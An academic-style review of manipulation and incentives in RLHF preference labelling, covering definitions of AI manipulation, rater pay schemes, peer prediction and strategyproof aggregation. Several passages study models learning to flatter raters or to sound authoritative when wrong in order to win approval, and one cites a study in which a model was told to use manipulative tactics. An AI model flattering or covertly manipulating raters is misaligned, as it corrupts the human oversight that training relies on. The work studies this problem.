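Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, divide the problem into four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

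A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF probably gives models an incentive to win raters' approval by any means available, and suggest this may explain why language models sound authoritative when they are wrong. But an incentive alone isn't enough for manipulation, because training may never produce the behaviour it would reward.

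Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. If a model learned that a rater disliked compliments and switched from compliments to feigned expertise, it would look as if it were planning. The test has to change what the model knows, not how developers train it, because retraining on new labels would change the behaviour of even a model that doesn't plan.

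Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because people who know about an influence are either persuaded, if they assent to it, or coerced, if they don't. Harm is harder to use as a criterion, because it requires judging which changes in a person are bad and what would have happened otherwise.

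If the definition leaves out intent, an accident can count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that, while trying out actions during training, does something covert and harmful once. The system had an incentive to do this, but it seems too strict to call a single accident manipulation.

Later papers differ on whether to define manipulation by intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) keeps intent as a criterion for this reason, and warns that covertness is a useful but imperfect proxy for manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) requires intention, incentive and deniability. By contrast, *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in conversations, sorts tactics by how they work, and its list includes gaining trust through "excessive catering".

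Klenk's definition of manipulation excludes accidents without requiring intent. He defines it as influence that aims at an effect through means that weren't chosen to show the target reasons. The aim can be a function instead of a mental state. A recommender system's prompt to watch another video has the function of keeping people watching, whether or not anyone intended to manipulate them. A habit of complimenting raters also has a function if training preserved it because it raised scores, whereas a single random compliment has none. Klenk discussed chatbots tuned for effective influence as a future possibility, but RLHF already rewards models for winning approval.

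RLHF preserves both flattery and accurate explanations because raters score them highly. If this makes flattery manipulative, every good answer from an RLHF-trained model would seem to be manipulative too. The best reply is that a clear explanation gets approval by showing the rater why the answer is right, whereas a compliment gets it without telling the rater anything about the answer.

### Five cases

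Some examples from data collection show how these accounts differ. Suppose a developer tells raters in its guidelines to value brevity, pays them a bonus for agreeing with the majority, preselects one answer on the screen, and trains them to judge by the formula its algorithm assumes they use. Suppose also that the model, which has no intentions, flatters the rater.

| Case | Hidden influence | Damaged reasoning | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
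|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity guidelines | No | No | No | No | No |
| Majority bonus | No | No | No | If it exploits raters' need for money | Depends on why the employer chose it |
| Preselected answer | If the designer meant its purpose to go unnoticed | Yes, if intended | If meant to mislead | No | If chosen because it moves labels |
| Formula training | Not if raters know its purpose | No | Not if presented as a convention | No | If chosen only because it produces conformity |
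| Unintended flattery | No | Only if intent isn't required | No | No | Yes |

The brevity guidelines pass every test as long as the developer gives its real reasons for them. If the developer says that users like short answers, but its motive is that short answers cost less to generate, the guidelines resemble the cigarette warnings paid for by the alcohol industry.

On Susser and colleagues' account, a published bonus for matching the majority is persuasion, much like overtime pay. The rater isn't confused, and she may be right that guessing the majority's choice pays better than reporting her own. But her label no longer reflects her judgment. Rudinow described a man who feigns suicidal intent to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist there sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit him. Like the psychiatrist,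 a rater who wants the bonus acts against her own assessment because of the rules. Some philosophers call this manipulating the situation, while others reserve "manipulation" for tampering with a person's attitudes.

The case of the preselected answer depends most on details. Raters can see the preselection but may not notice its effect on them. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar feature in Uber's app, which lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. They don't consider it obviously manipulative, because drivers probably understand what is happening. A preselected answer might be acceptable for the same reason. But if a company preselects its own model's answer so that hurried raters will leave it in place, raters who think the preselection is a software accident are mistaken about its purpose. Carroll and colleagues discuss organ donation forms, where making donation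 the default greatly increases registrations because changing a default takes effort. They write that this might be a beneficial manipulation, but that one could still call it harmful because it overrides deliberation.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge by a formula. Their subjects compared short stretches of behaviour, such as two routes a vehicle took in a simple game. One formula adds up the points gained along each route, and another measures how far each move fell short of the best one available. The researchers wanted to change how people turn their goals into preferences, without changing the goals. If raters know what the formula is for, the training is a form of instruction. However, the researchers also argue that developers might want raters to follow a chosen formula even if a perfect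 description of natural human judgment existed, because the chosen formula may be easier to compute with. For Klenk, a developer who adopts a type of training or wording only because it produces the most conformity is indifferent to whether it helps raters see reasons.

Susser and colleagues and Noggle would say that unintended flattery doesn't manipulate the rater, even if it makes her trust the answer more than she should. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) similarly treats sycophancy as a more complex case than strategic deception. But developers have intentions even if the model doesn't. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that wanting a result and being reckless about how to get it is enough for manipulation. A developer who learns that compliments raise scores, and keeps training on those scores because users come back more often, meets that description.

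### Bias without manipulation, and manipulation without bias

Fatigue can bias labels without anyone manipulating the raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that tiredness explains one of their failed results, in which people who had learned a formula did not follow it in a new setting. If the goal is to collect the judgments of rested raters, and tired raters fall back on the shorter answer, their labels are biased. A manager who scheduled long shifts to wear down raters' resistance to a particular answer, however, would be manipulating them.

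Manipulation can also reduce bias. Suppose raters compare two answers about a medication dose and answer A is correct, so the target is 100% for A. Without help, 70% choose A. If the developer looks up the dose and quietly preselects A, the share rises to 90% and the bias shrinks from −30 points to −10.

Susser and colleagues would still call this manipulation. In a similar example, a martini lover has agreed that she shouldn't drink tonight, and her friends post articles about calories where she will see them, without telling her why. She makes a better decision, but her friends have covertly steered it. On Noggle's trickery account, the developer's conduct would not count as manipulation, since the developer isn't trying to give raters a false belief. The philosopher Massimo Renzo takes a middle position, that making people do the right thing for the wrong reason can be manipulation. For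 data collection, the stricter view seems right, because the 90% looks like independent confirmation of the dose, but part of it is the developer's own opinion repeated by the raters.

### What a data collector can test

The easiest test is whether a feature changes labels. A developer can randomly assign raters to screens with and without a preselected answer, or show the same answer with and without a compliment, and compare the labels. This is an invariance test, and it doesn't require a theory of manipulation.

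Covertness is also partly testable. The philosopher Alan Strudler described one form of manipulation as an influence that works only because the target is unaware of it. Researchers can test for this by telling a random half of the raters about the feature. Suppose 50% choose A on a neutral screen, 62% when the interface preselects it, and 53% when raters also know that the preselection carries no information. Then 9 of the 12 percentage points added by preselection depended on raters not knowing this, though raters who hear about an influence may overcorrect for it. Asking raters afterwards whether they noticed anything gives weaker evidence because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people can be mistaken about how a system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

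Searching answers for manipulative language is less reliable than either test. Klenk gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Akbulut and colleagues measured both the language and its results in nine studies with 10,101 participants. They compared people who read static information with people who talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had either told to use manipulative tactics or only given a covert goal. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. The measure of change also included the effects of legitimate persuasion, so it couldn't show how much was due to manipulation.

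None of these tests shows why a feature is there, but trickery and Klenk's account both depend on purpose, and Susser and colleagues require intent. Klenk's account adapts best to rating because it covers both developers and models. A feature manipulates raters if it changes their labels without giving them a reason relevant to the question they were asked, and if someone chose it, or training preserved it, for that effect. Random assignment can show whether a compliment or a preselected button changes labels. To find out whether a developer chose the button for that effect, an auditor would need design records and the results the team used to choose between screens. For a model, the training objective and the scores that flattering answers received can show whether training rewarded flattery. They can't show whether the model plans to flatter, but this definition doesn't require it to.

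## Pay, quality checks and working conditions

Most paid raters want a decent return on their time and have no stake in how the finished model answers. Their pay can still distort the labels. A rater can save effort by clicking without reading, or read both answers carefully and then record the one she thinks her employer or the other raters favour.

Paying raters a bonus for matching a reference answer is the usual remedy for careless clicking, but it makes conformity worse because raters who honestly disagree with the reference also lose the bonus. Carelessness mostly adds random noise, but raters who give the expected answer tend to have similar ideas about what others want, so their misreports add up to a systematic error.

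### Test questions with known answers

To catch careless work, employers mix in questions whose answers they already know. Suppose reading an item carefully takes a rater extra time worth 4 cents and raises her chance of getting a test question right from 50% to 90%. If every item were a test, a bonus of just over 10 cents per correct answer would make careful reading worthwhile. If one item in ten is a test and she can't tell which, she has to read all ten carefully to improve her odds on one, so the bonus has to exceed $1.

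Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways to pay people for honest reports that nobody can verify, and advises against using them where the employer can verify the answer. In that case, raters earn the most by reporting honestly, whatever the other raters do, even if the employer checks only a small share of the work.

Most preference labels have no answer key. An employer can create one by asking an expert which output she prefers, but the test measures agreement with the expert. If the expert and 80% of the public prefer A, a careful rater from the other 20% fails the question. After a few failures, the rater will probably learn what the expert likes. That may suit a developer who wants raters to extend the designers' judgment, but it distorts a survey of a community's views. The employer could test raters only on pairs where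 nearly everyone agrees. However, raters may recognise those pairs, and answering easy questions carefully is only weak evidence that they take the same care with hard ones.

### What the employer can observe

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study this problem with a principal-agent model, the standard economic description of an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works. The rater chooses η, the share of items she judges carefully, and tosses a coin on the rest. More care costs her more effort. The employer can't observe η. It sees only how often her labels match a second label on the same items, and the chance of a match is

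P(match) = (1 + cη) / 2

If an expert gives the second label, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where p is the chance that a careful rater picks the first answer and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. When opinion on most pairs is close to evenly split, c is close to zero and the match rate gives almost no information about effort.

Liu and colleagues propose getting the second label more cheaply by showing the rater some of the same items again. Then c = 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that a careful rater's second answer amounts to a fresh guess. Their main calculations use a δ of 0.02. The table applies the formula to a rater who is always careful and to one who is careful on 80% of items. The last column roughly estimates how many checked items an employer would need to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way.

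| Source of the second label | Match rate, always careful | Match rate, careful on 80% | Checked items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear pairs (p and pₑ both 95%) | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| Expert, close pairs (p and pₑ both 60%) | 52.0% | 51.6% | about 170,000 |
| The same rater | 99.0% | 89.2% | about 50 |

For a more realistic estimate, Liu and colleagues used preference models as stand-ins for the public's true preferences on four preference datasets. On three of the four, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. They point out that if a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them. A company that could afford this could hire experts to do the labelling instead, but it would still need a way to check their work.

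The apparent advantage of repeated items depends on the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will match herself every time. Swapping the two answers on the screen won't expose her either, though it will catch someone who always clicks on the left. Repeats therefore detect random clicking but miss shared shortcuts, which do more damage. A bonus for consistency makes shortcuts more attractive, since following a fixed rule is the surest way to earn it, while a conscientious rater who changes her mind on reflection loses money.

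### Bonuses and proportional pay

Having chosen a check, the employer has to turn the match rate into pay. It can offer a fixed bonus to everyone above a cut-off, or pay in proportion to the match rate. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the employer observes η directly and pays for it. With n checked items, the employer's loss relative to this ideal shrinks at these rates:

- cut-off bonus: 1 / √(I · n · log n)
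- proportional pay: 1 / (I · n)

Here I = c² / (1 − c²η²) measures how much each checked item reveals about effort, with η set at its ideal level. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus. There is also a proof that no contract can beat the 1/n rate.

The loss arises because even a careful rater sometimes mismatches by chance, and a rater who dislikes risk wants extra pay to accept a wage that depends partly on luck. Under proportional pay, one unlucky mismatch costs her little, but near a cut-off it can cost her the whole bonus. If raters didn't mind risk, proportional pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

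These results are theorems and calculations based on assumed preferences, and Liu and colleagues did not pay any raters under either contract. Raters in the model choose only how hard to work, so it doesn't cover a rater who judges carefully and then misreports.

### Why an agreement bonus suppresses minority views

Employers can check raters' work without paying experts by comparing the raters' labels with each other. Suppose a rater earns 10 cents whenever her label matches a randomly chosen rater's. She prefers B but expects 70% of the others to choose A. She therefore expects to earn an average of 7 cents if she reports A and 3 cents if she reports B.

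Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, 40% prefer B, and all of them expect 70% to choose A. If they all choose the answer they expect to earn them more, the recorded share for A rises from 60% to 100%. This biases the labels by 40 percentage points, even though the raters agree perfectly.

In Lehmann's example from image labelling, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type just "lynx", because few others will know the species. An expert rater who notices a subtle error in a fluent answer has a similar incentive to give the rating that less expert raters would give.

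Paying raters for agreement does less harm if they believe most people share their opinion, and psychologists have found that people often overestimate how many do. It can also work when the reference group knows more than the rater. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2021), who gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. Some earned more for predicting the forecasts of a team of highly skilled forecasters, and they were significantly more accurate than people whose pay didn't depend on accuracy. They did about as well as people scored against the real outcomes, and spent as much time. Presumably they treated the experts' forecasts as a good guide to the truth. This is encouraging for factual questions, but on questions of taste or politics, raters with the same incentive would learn to imitate the reference group.

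### Peer prediction

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a method that compares raters without paying them simply for agreeing. It treats each rater's report as a forecast of what another rater will say, and pays the rater according to how good the forecast was.

Suppose people who prefer A expect 80% of others to prefer A, while people who prefer B expect 70% of others to prefer A. The employer knows both figures. If a rater reports A, the employer enters a forecast of 80% A and 20% B. If she reports B, it enters 70% A and 30% B. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to another rater's report. Scores closer to zero are better.

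| Rater's real preference | Expected score if she reports A | Expected score if she reports B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.500 | −0.526 |
| B | −0.639 | −0.611 |

The rater who prefers B still expects most people to choose A, but she now does better by reporting B, because that report leads to the forecast she believes. Her advantage is small, at less than 0.03.

The method assumes that the employer knows what raters believed beforehand and that everyone with the same preference draws the same conclusion from it. Lehmann thinks these assumptions are unlikely to hold in most real applications. Honesty is also only an equilibrium, meaning that a rater does best by being honest if the others are honest too. A strategyproof procedure would offer a stronger guarantee, because no rater could gain by misreporting, no matter what the others did.

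Other equilibria are uninformative. If everyone reports A without reading anything, each rater scores log 0.8, or −0.22, which beats anything in the table.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) removed the need for the employer to know the raters' beliefs. Raters say which output they prefer and predict what share of the other raters will prefer each one. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

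For an answer k, this part of the score is ln(x/y), where x is the share of raters who chose k and y is the geometric mean of the raters' predictions for that share. If 40% of raters choose B and the average prediction was 30%, everyone who chose B scores ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. Everyone who chose A scores ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.15, even though most raters chose A. A second part of the score penalises inaccurate predictions. A rater who predicted 30% for B would lose about 0.02 here.

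The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others. In the earlier example, people who prefer B expect 30% to agree with them, while people who prefer A expect only 20% to choose B. A rater who prefers B therefore expects B to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. Prelec showed that honest answers then maximise the expected score, even for people who know they are in the minority.

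This still requires raters to start with the same beliefs, and Lehmann cites public datasets in which people's starting beliefs often differ a lot. It also requires a large group. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the necessary size depends on raters' starting beliefs, which the employer doesn't know. Researchers later designed versions that work with three people.

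The uninformative equilibria also remain. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* explains that when the two parts of the score have equal weight, the scores sum to zero across the group, so honest raters earn zero on average. Raters also earn zero if they all report A and predict that everyone else will, which they can do without reading anything. Putting less weight on the predictions gives honest groups a higher average, but a group that swapped the two labels throughout would earn just as much.

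### Evidence from people

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Players imagined trick-or-treating at a house that gave out M&M's and gummy bears, without knowing which of two types it was. One type gave M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Each player secretly received a sweet and then claimed to have one kind or the other. In the first version, each player earned 91 cents a round on average if everyone was honest, and $1.50 if everyone claimed M&M's.

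Over 20 rounds, the share of three-player games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. About 5% of games ended with everyone honest. Gao and colleagues then tried four-player rules that paid less for uniform claims than for honesty. In one version, players earned 15 cents for uniform claims and 50 cents for honesty. The players mostly stopped coordinating on one sweet, but no game settled on honesty.

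A further 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. The experiment's design favoured flat pay, because telling the truth took no effort, players had many rounds to learn to coordinate, and the instructions stressed that they could claim either sweet. Still, the result suggests that an elaborate payment rule can give people a reason to misreport that they wouldn't otherwise have.

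Tests of the Bayesian truth serum look better, but the method is hard to explain, so most of them tested the effect of simply telling participants that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that it improves accuracy slightly but consistently. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognised, including made-up ones, and paid some of them for every name they claimed to know. Telling people that honesty paid best removed nearly all of the resulting exaggeration. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found that a similar message slightly reduced the influence of a preselected answer in a survey.

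There is less evidence that the scoring itself works. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who saw their scores without any claim about honesty gradually claimed to know fewer made-up names. Lehmann considers this weak evidence and calls the evidence for the whole family of methods "limited and generally weak".

Telling raters that honesty earns the most may itself be manipulative. The claim is true only if the assumptions behind it hold and the other raters are honest too, which no employer can promise. An employer who states it as fact is trying to give raters a false belief, which is trickery on Noggle's account even though the purpose is to get honest answers.

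### Payments designed for preference comparisons

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for pairwise comparisons that doesn't ask raters for predictions. Suppose one rater compares answers A and B, a second compares A with another answer, C, and a third compares B with C. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. The first rater, after picking A, therefore gets a bonus if the third says that C beats B, and a penalty if the second says that C beats A. If all three click without reading, the bonuses and penalties cancel out on average.

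The researchers tested this with existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. Over 75% of people would have come out ahead with payments based on their real rankings, compared with about 50% when every comparison was replaced with a coin toss. The theory assumes that people compare items in similar ways, so the researchers chose a fairly uniform group of women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same regions and had taken over five minutes to answer. Tests with a looser selection gave similar results. Nobody received money, and the tests covered random answers, not strategic ones.

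Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, also propose paying raters for agreement, but on rankings. Each rater ranks several outputs and earns more for every pair that she and another randomly chosen rater put in the same order. If one ranks A, B, C and the other B, A, C, they agree on two pairs out of three. Under the paper's assumptions, ranking honestly gives a rater the best chance of earning more than any given amount, so it is her best choice even if she dislikes risk.

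Real pay is rarely proportional to a score. A rater who needs a certain score to keep her job has reason to give the answers most likely to reach it, which may not be the ones that score highest on average. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found that no earlier method naturally keeps honesty the best strategy under such pay without strong assumptions. They proposed one that does for questions with two possible answers.

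The theorems showing that agreement pay can be truthful when raters report rankings assume that the items are interchangeable before anyone forms an impression. Under that assumption, a rater who prefers B has no reason to think that others will prefer A. But raters of chatbot answers often have such a reason. If A is long and neatly formatted, and a rater knows that most people like this, she may prefer B and still expect A to win. She then earns more by reporting A under either payment rule. The theorems don't cover this case, so they offer no protection against a popular bias that raters know about.

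*Carrot and Stick* acknowledges a similar limit for polarised questions, such as political ones, where a rater's pay may depend on people who disagree with her. Its assumptions fit questions where people broadly agree about quality, which are also the questions where an employer could most easily use test items instead.

### Time limits and help from AI

Working conditions affect effort as much as formal bonuses do. If a task pays $10 and takes ten minutes to skim or fifteen to do properly, a rater who does it properly earns $40 an hour instead of $60. The communications specialist whose client cut the time per task faced this choice with every label.

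Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise public reporting of low take-home pay, insecure contracts, high daily workloads and vendors who bill clients far more than they pay workers across the wider industry. Most of this reporting concerns content moderation and safety labelling, and they caution that direct evidence about preference ranking is limited. Conditions may also vary widely, since AI companies now recruit well-paid experts whose situation differs greatly from that of a moderator on a daily quota.

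Raters under time pressure can also ask a chatbot which answer is better. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows how AI help can affect labels, though in this study the researchers supplied the suggestions openly. Judged against the majority votes of people who worked without suggestions, GPT-4 scored 0.47 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and Llama scored 0.44. Llama's score rose to 0.62 when the researchers used GPT-4's labels as the answer key. They also found that judging a model against labels people made by reviewing AI suggestions significantly inflates its measured performance.

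Raters' secret use of chatbots would be harder to detect than random clicking. Two raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other, answer repeated items consistently and pass factual test questions. A bonus for agreement would reward them, because a shared chatbot lets raters coordinate without communicating. The developer would then pay human rates for AI labels and record them as independent human judgments.

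### Whether distress shifts preferences

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could change what raters prefer, as well as how hard they work. They hypothesise that raters under sustained distress come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and put off practical advice. The distress might come from disturbing prompts in the preference work itself, or carry over from safety labelling for the same vendor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data yet and don't claim that this happened in training any particular model.

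The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation will grow with the amount of distressing material she has seen. Testing this requires records that only companies and their vendors hold. The other four predictions concern models. One is that the style will be strongest in replies about grief or loneliness and nearly absent from replies to factual questions.

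The audit plan uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. Researchers would sample at least five replies per prompt and measure features such as how early validation appears and how much there is relative to advice. A pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly released model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that because GPT-4o, not human raters, supplied the preference ratings for that model, the pilot can show whether the measurements work but not whether distressed people caused any pattern it finds.

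Model outputs alone probably can't settle the question, because a company might deliberately train its model to be warm towards unhappy users. Evidence from raters would be more informative. If their preferences stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for topic, model version and changes in instructions, that would weaken the hypothesis. A developer could also randomly assign raters to different schedules, or vary how many distressing items they see before they all judge the same set of comparisons. This would test whether preferences stay the same under different working conditions, and it would also detect ordinary fatigue.

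### What payment can secure

Employers can use pay to secure effort when they can check part of the work. People may need less elaborate incentives to answer honestly, since most people in the Halloween game told the truth for a flat wage. For contested questions, a sensible starting point is to pay for adequate time, test attention on separate items that have correct answers, and avoid bonuses for agreement.

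Careful, honest raters can still judge wrongly. Suppose 70% of them find a confident wrong answer more convincing than a correct one. Even if the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that rewards honesty, works perfectly, 70% will still choose the wrong answer, because that is what they honestly think. A larger bonus won't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to spot the error.

A rater who has no preference between two replies to "Hello" can't answer truthfully if the form offers only A and B, but all of these schemes still pay her to pick one. The employer could let her be candid by paying the same for "no preference" as for a choice. Careless raters could then select "no preference" every time to finish quickly, so the employer would need to include some pairs with a clear answer to catch them.

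## Raters who want to steer the model

Some raters care how the finished model will behave, and a bonus of a few cents won't change that. Suppose five of them rate how often a chatbot should add safety warnings, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the developer sets the model to the average. They want 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, so honest reports average 4.4. The rater who wants 8 can raise this to 4.8 by reporting 10. The others can exaggerate too, and once no one can gain by changing their report, the first three report 1 and the other two report 10. The average is then 4.6, close to the honest 4.4, but the reports no longer show that anyone wanted 3 or 5.

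Using the median, or middle report, removes the temptation. The median is 4 whether the last rater reports 8 or 10, and she could only lower it, by reporting less than 4. The median is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, as long as each rater prefers results closer to her ideal. A rater who wanted 8 but hated half-measures, and so preferred 3 to 4, could gain by reporting 1, which would lower the median to 3.

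### Exaggerating with a choice between two answers

Most raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them on a ten-point scale. They can still have a reason to lie, because a reward model scores many answers together, so a label on one pair can change which answer scores higher in another. They would have no such reason if a majority vote on that one pair decided what the model said.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when raters differ in ways the developer can't see, standard RLHF in effect ranks answers by a Borda count, which gives raters a reason to misreport. In a Borda count, an answer earns a point each time a rater places it above another answer. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. If the two who favour B falsely label C as better than A, B wins instead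 of A.

| | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Two raters bury A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Raters can also exaggerate a preference by choosing too consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, picking A over B 60% of the time implies a score gap of 0.41 between them, while picking A 99% of the time implies a gap of 4.6. A rater who mildly prefers A can therefore make that preference look about eleven times as strong by almost always picking A.

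### One rater against the rest

The main theoretical treatment comes from Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of k raters labels a fixed set of n pairs. Her reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as its length or warmth, and the developer wants the model that gives the raters the highest average reward. A training method is strategyproof if, for every rater i and any labels from the others,

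E[J_i(π(D_i, D_others))] ≥ E[J_i(π(D̃_i, D_others))]

Here π(D) is the model that the method trains from dataset D, and J_i is how much rater i benefits from it. D_i contains her honest labels, and D̃_i contains the labels she would give if she pretended to have other weights. A method is ε-strategyproof if she can gain at most ε by pretending.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show with a small example that a rater can gain by labeling dishonestly under existing methods. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. With honest labels, A's total is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the model learns to give A. If the first rater labels as though she disliked warmth, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the model learns to give B. Her reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to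 0. MaxMin-RLHF, a method that protects the worst-off rater, fails in a similar way.

The damage can be much larger, even with only one dishonest rater. In a numerical version of their worst case, ten raters want accuracy, each with a weight of 1, and an eleventh wants only jokes. Answer A is accurate. Answer B contains one faint joke and many bullet points, which no rater cares about. The method accepts weights of up to 10, so the eleventh rater can outweigh the other ten combined by labeling as if she cared strongly about bullet points. Answer B then wins, and the raters' true total reward drops from 9.9 to 0.1. The example depends on the other raters having mild preferences and on an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany the joke.

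### Why no rule fixes this in general

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total reward, however many labels it has. With five raters, that is 20%.

The proof treats RLHF on a single prompt as an election, with several possible answers as the candidates and the raters as the voters. A rater's reward is 1 for her favourite answer, just under 1 for her second choice and almost nothing for the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. But the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, establishes that a voting rule with three or more possible winners is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite.

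A dictatorship reduces the total reward when the other raters disagree with the dictator. Suppose rater 1 ranks answer A first and B second, while the other four rank B first and A last. If rater 1 dictates, the total reward is about 1, whereas B would have given almost 5. A rule that only chooses between two fixed answers avoids dictatorship but gives an even lower total reward when the raters like neither.

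Adding randomness doesn't help much, because a later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof rule that uses it must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two candidates. Suppose each of the five raters has a different favourite, but they all share a second choice that they value almost as much. Following a randomly chosen rater gives a total reward of about 1, and the shared second choice, worth almost 5, practically never wins. But if nobody's reward is negative, following a random one of k raters always gives at least 1/k of the best total on average, so a developer can reach the bound but not beat it.

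The theorem concerns the worst case and places no limits on raters' preferences. A developer can avoid its conclusion by accepting a weaker guarantee or by assuming something about what raters want. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls strict strategyproofness too restrictive for most purposes and uses a weaker guarantee, which limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

### The median algorithm

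Kleine Buening and colleagues combine both approaches. Their algorithm fits a separate set of weights to each rater's labels, with a margin of error around each estimate. It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature. Finally, it chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic weights within those margins.

The algorithm assumes that the model can set each feature independently, so that any amount of warmth can go with any amount of detail. The model then moves each feature as far as it can, up if the median weight is positive and down if it is negative. In effect, raters decide each feature by majority vote. A rater who wants more warmth gains nothing by exaggerating, because her weight is already positive.

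If raters could state their weights directly, the algorithm would be exactly strategyproof. But it has to estimate the weights from labels, and an estimation error can flip the sign of a median, which leaves some room for manipulation. The most a rater can gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve it. This guarantee also requires the rater's labelled examples to cover every kind of behaviour that a misreport might produce in the model, whereas ordinary RLHF guarantees only need examples that cover the best behaviour.

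Real features often trade off against each other. For example, a reply can't be both very short and exhaustive. When raters have to choose between such goals, the guarantee for voting on each feature no longer holds. The impossibility proof uses this kind of conflict, since a model can't give two different answers at once.

The claim that the algorithm approaches the best possible model also looks too strong. The proof assumes that the median weight converges on the average weight as the number of raters grows. This is true when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike safety warnings (a weight of −1) and 40% badly want them (+3). The average is +0.6, so warnings would raise total reward, but the median is −1 however many raters there are, so the algorithm would remove the warnings.

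It also needs many labels from each person. Part of the error bound is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of labels from each, so if the developer doubles the number of raters, each must provide four times as many labels to keep that part steady. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave more complex reward functions and other models of choice to future work.

### Voting on one pair at a time

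The most recent reply to the impossibility result is more hopeful. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that only chooses between two given options, and they too assume that preferences are weighted sums of features. Having raters vote separately on each choice is strategyproof if extra votes for an option never hurt it, and so is following a randomly chosen rater on each choice. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply to a vote between two options, so the result doesn't contradict the 1/k bound. The result fits a system that decides which of two patients gets a kidney better than it fits a chatbot, which can answer a prompt in countless ways.

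Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, becomes strategyproof if raters choose without noise and the training questions match those the model will face. A rater who already picks her favourite every time can't exaggerate her preference by choosing more consistently. The trained model then gives everyone the same result, on average, as following a randomly chosen rater on each question.

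Both conditions are hard to meet. In the kidney allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, people changed their choice in 6.9% of repeated comparisons. The guarantee also requires the model to keep the mixture of answers that the labels imply, so it no longer applies if the developer optimises the model to give the higher-scoring answer every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes more generally that a reward model can combine preferences in a desirable way and still produce a language model that doesn't.

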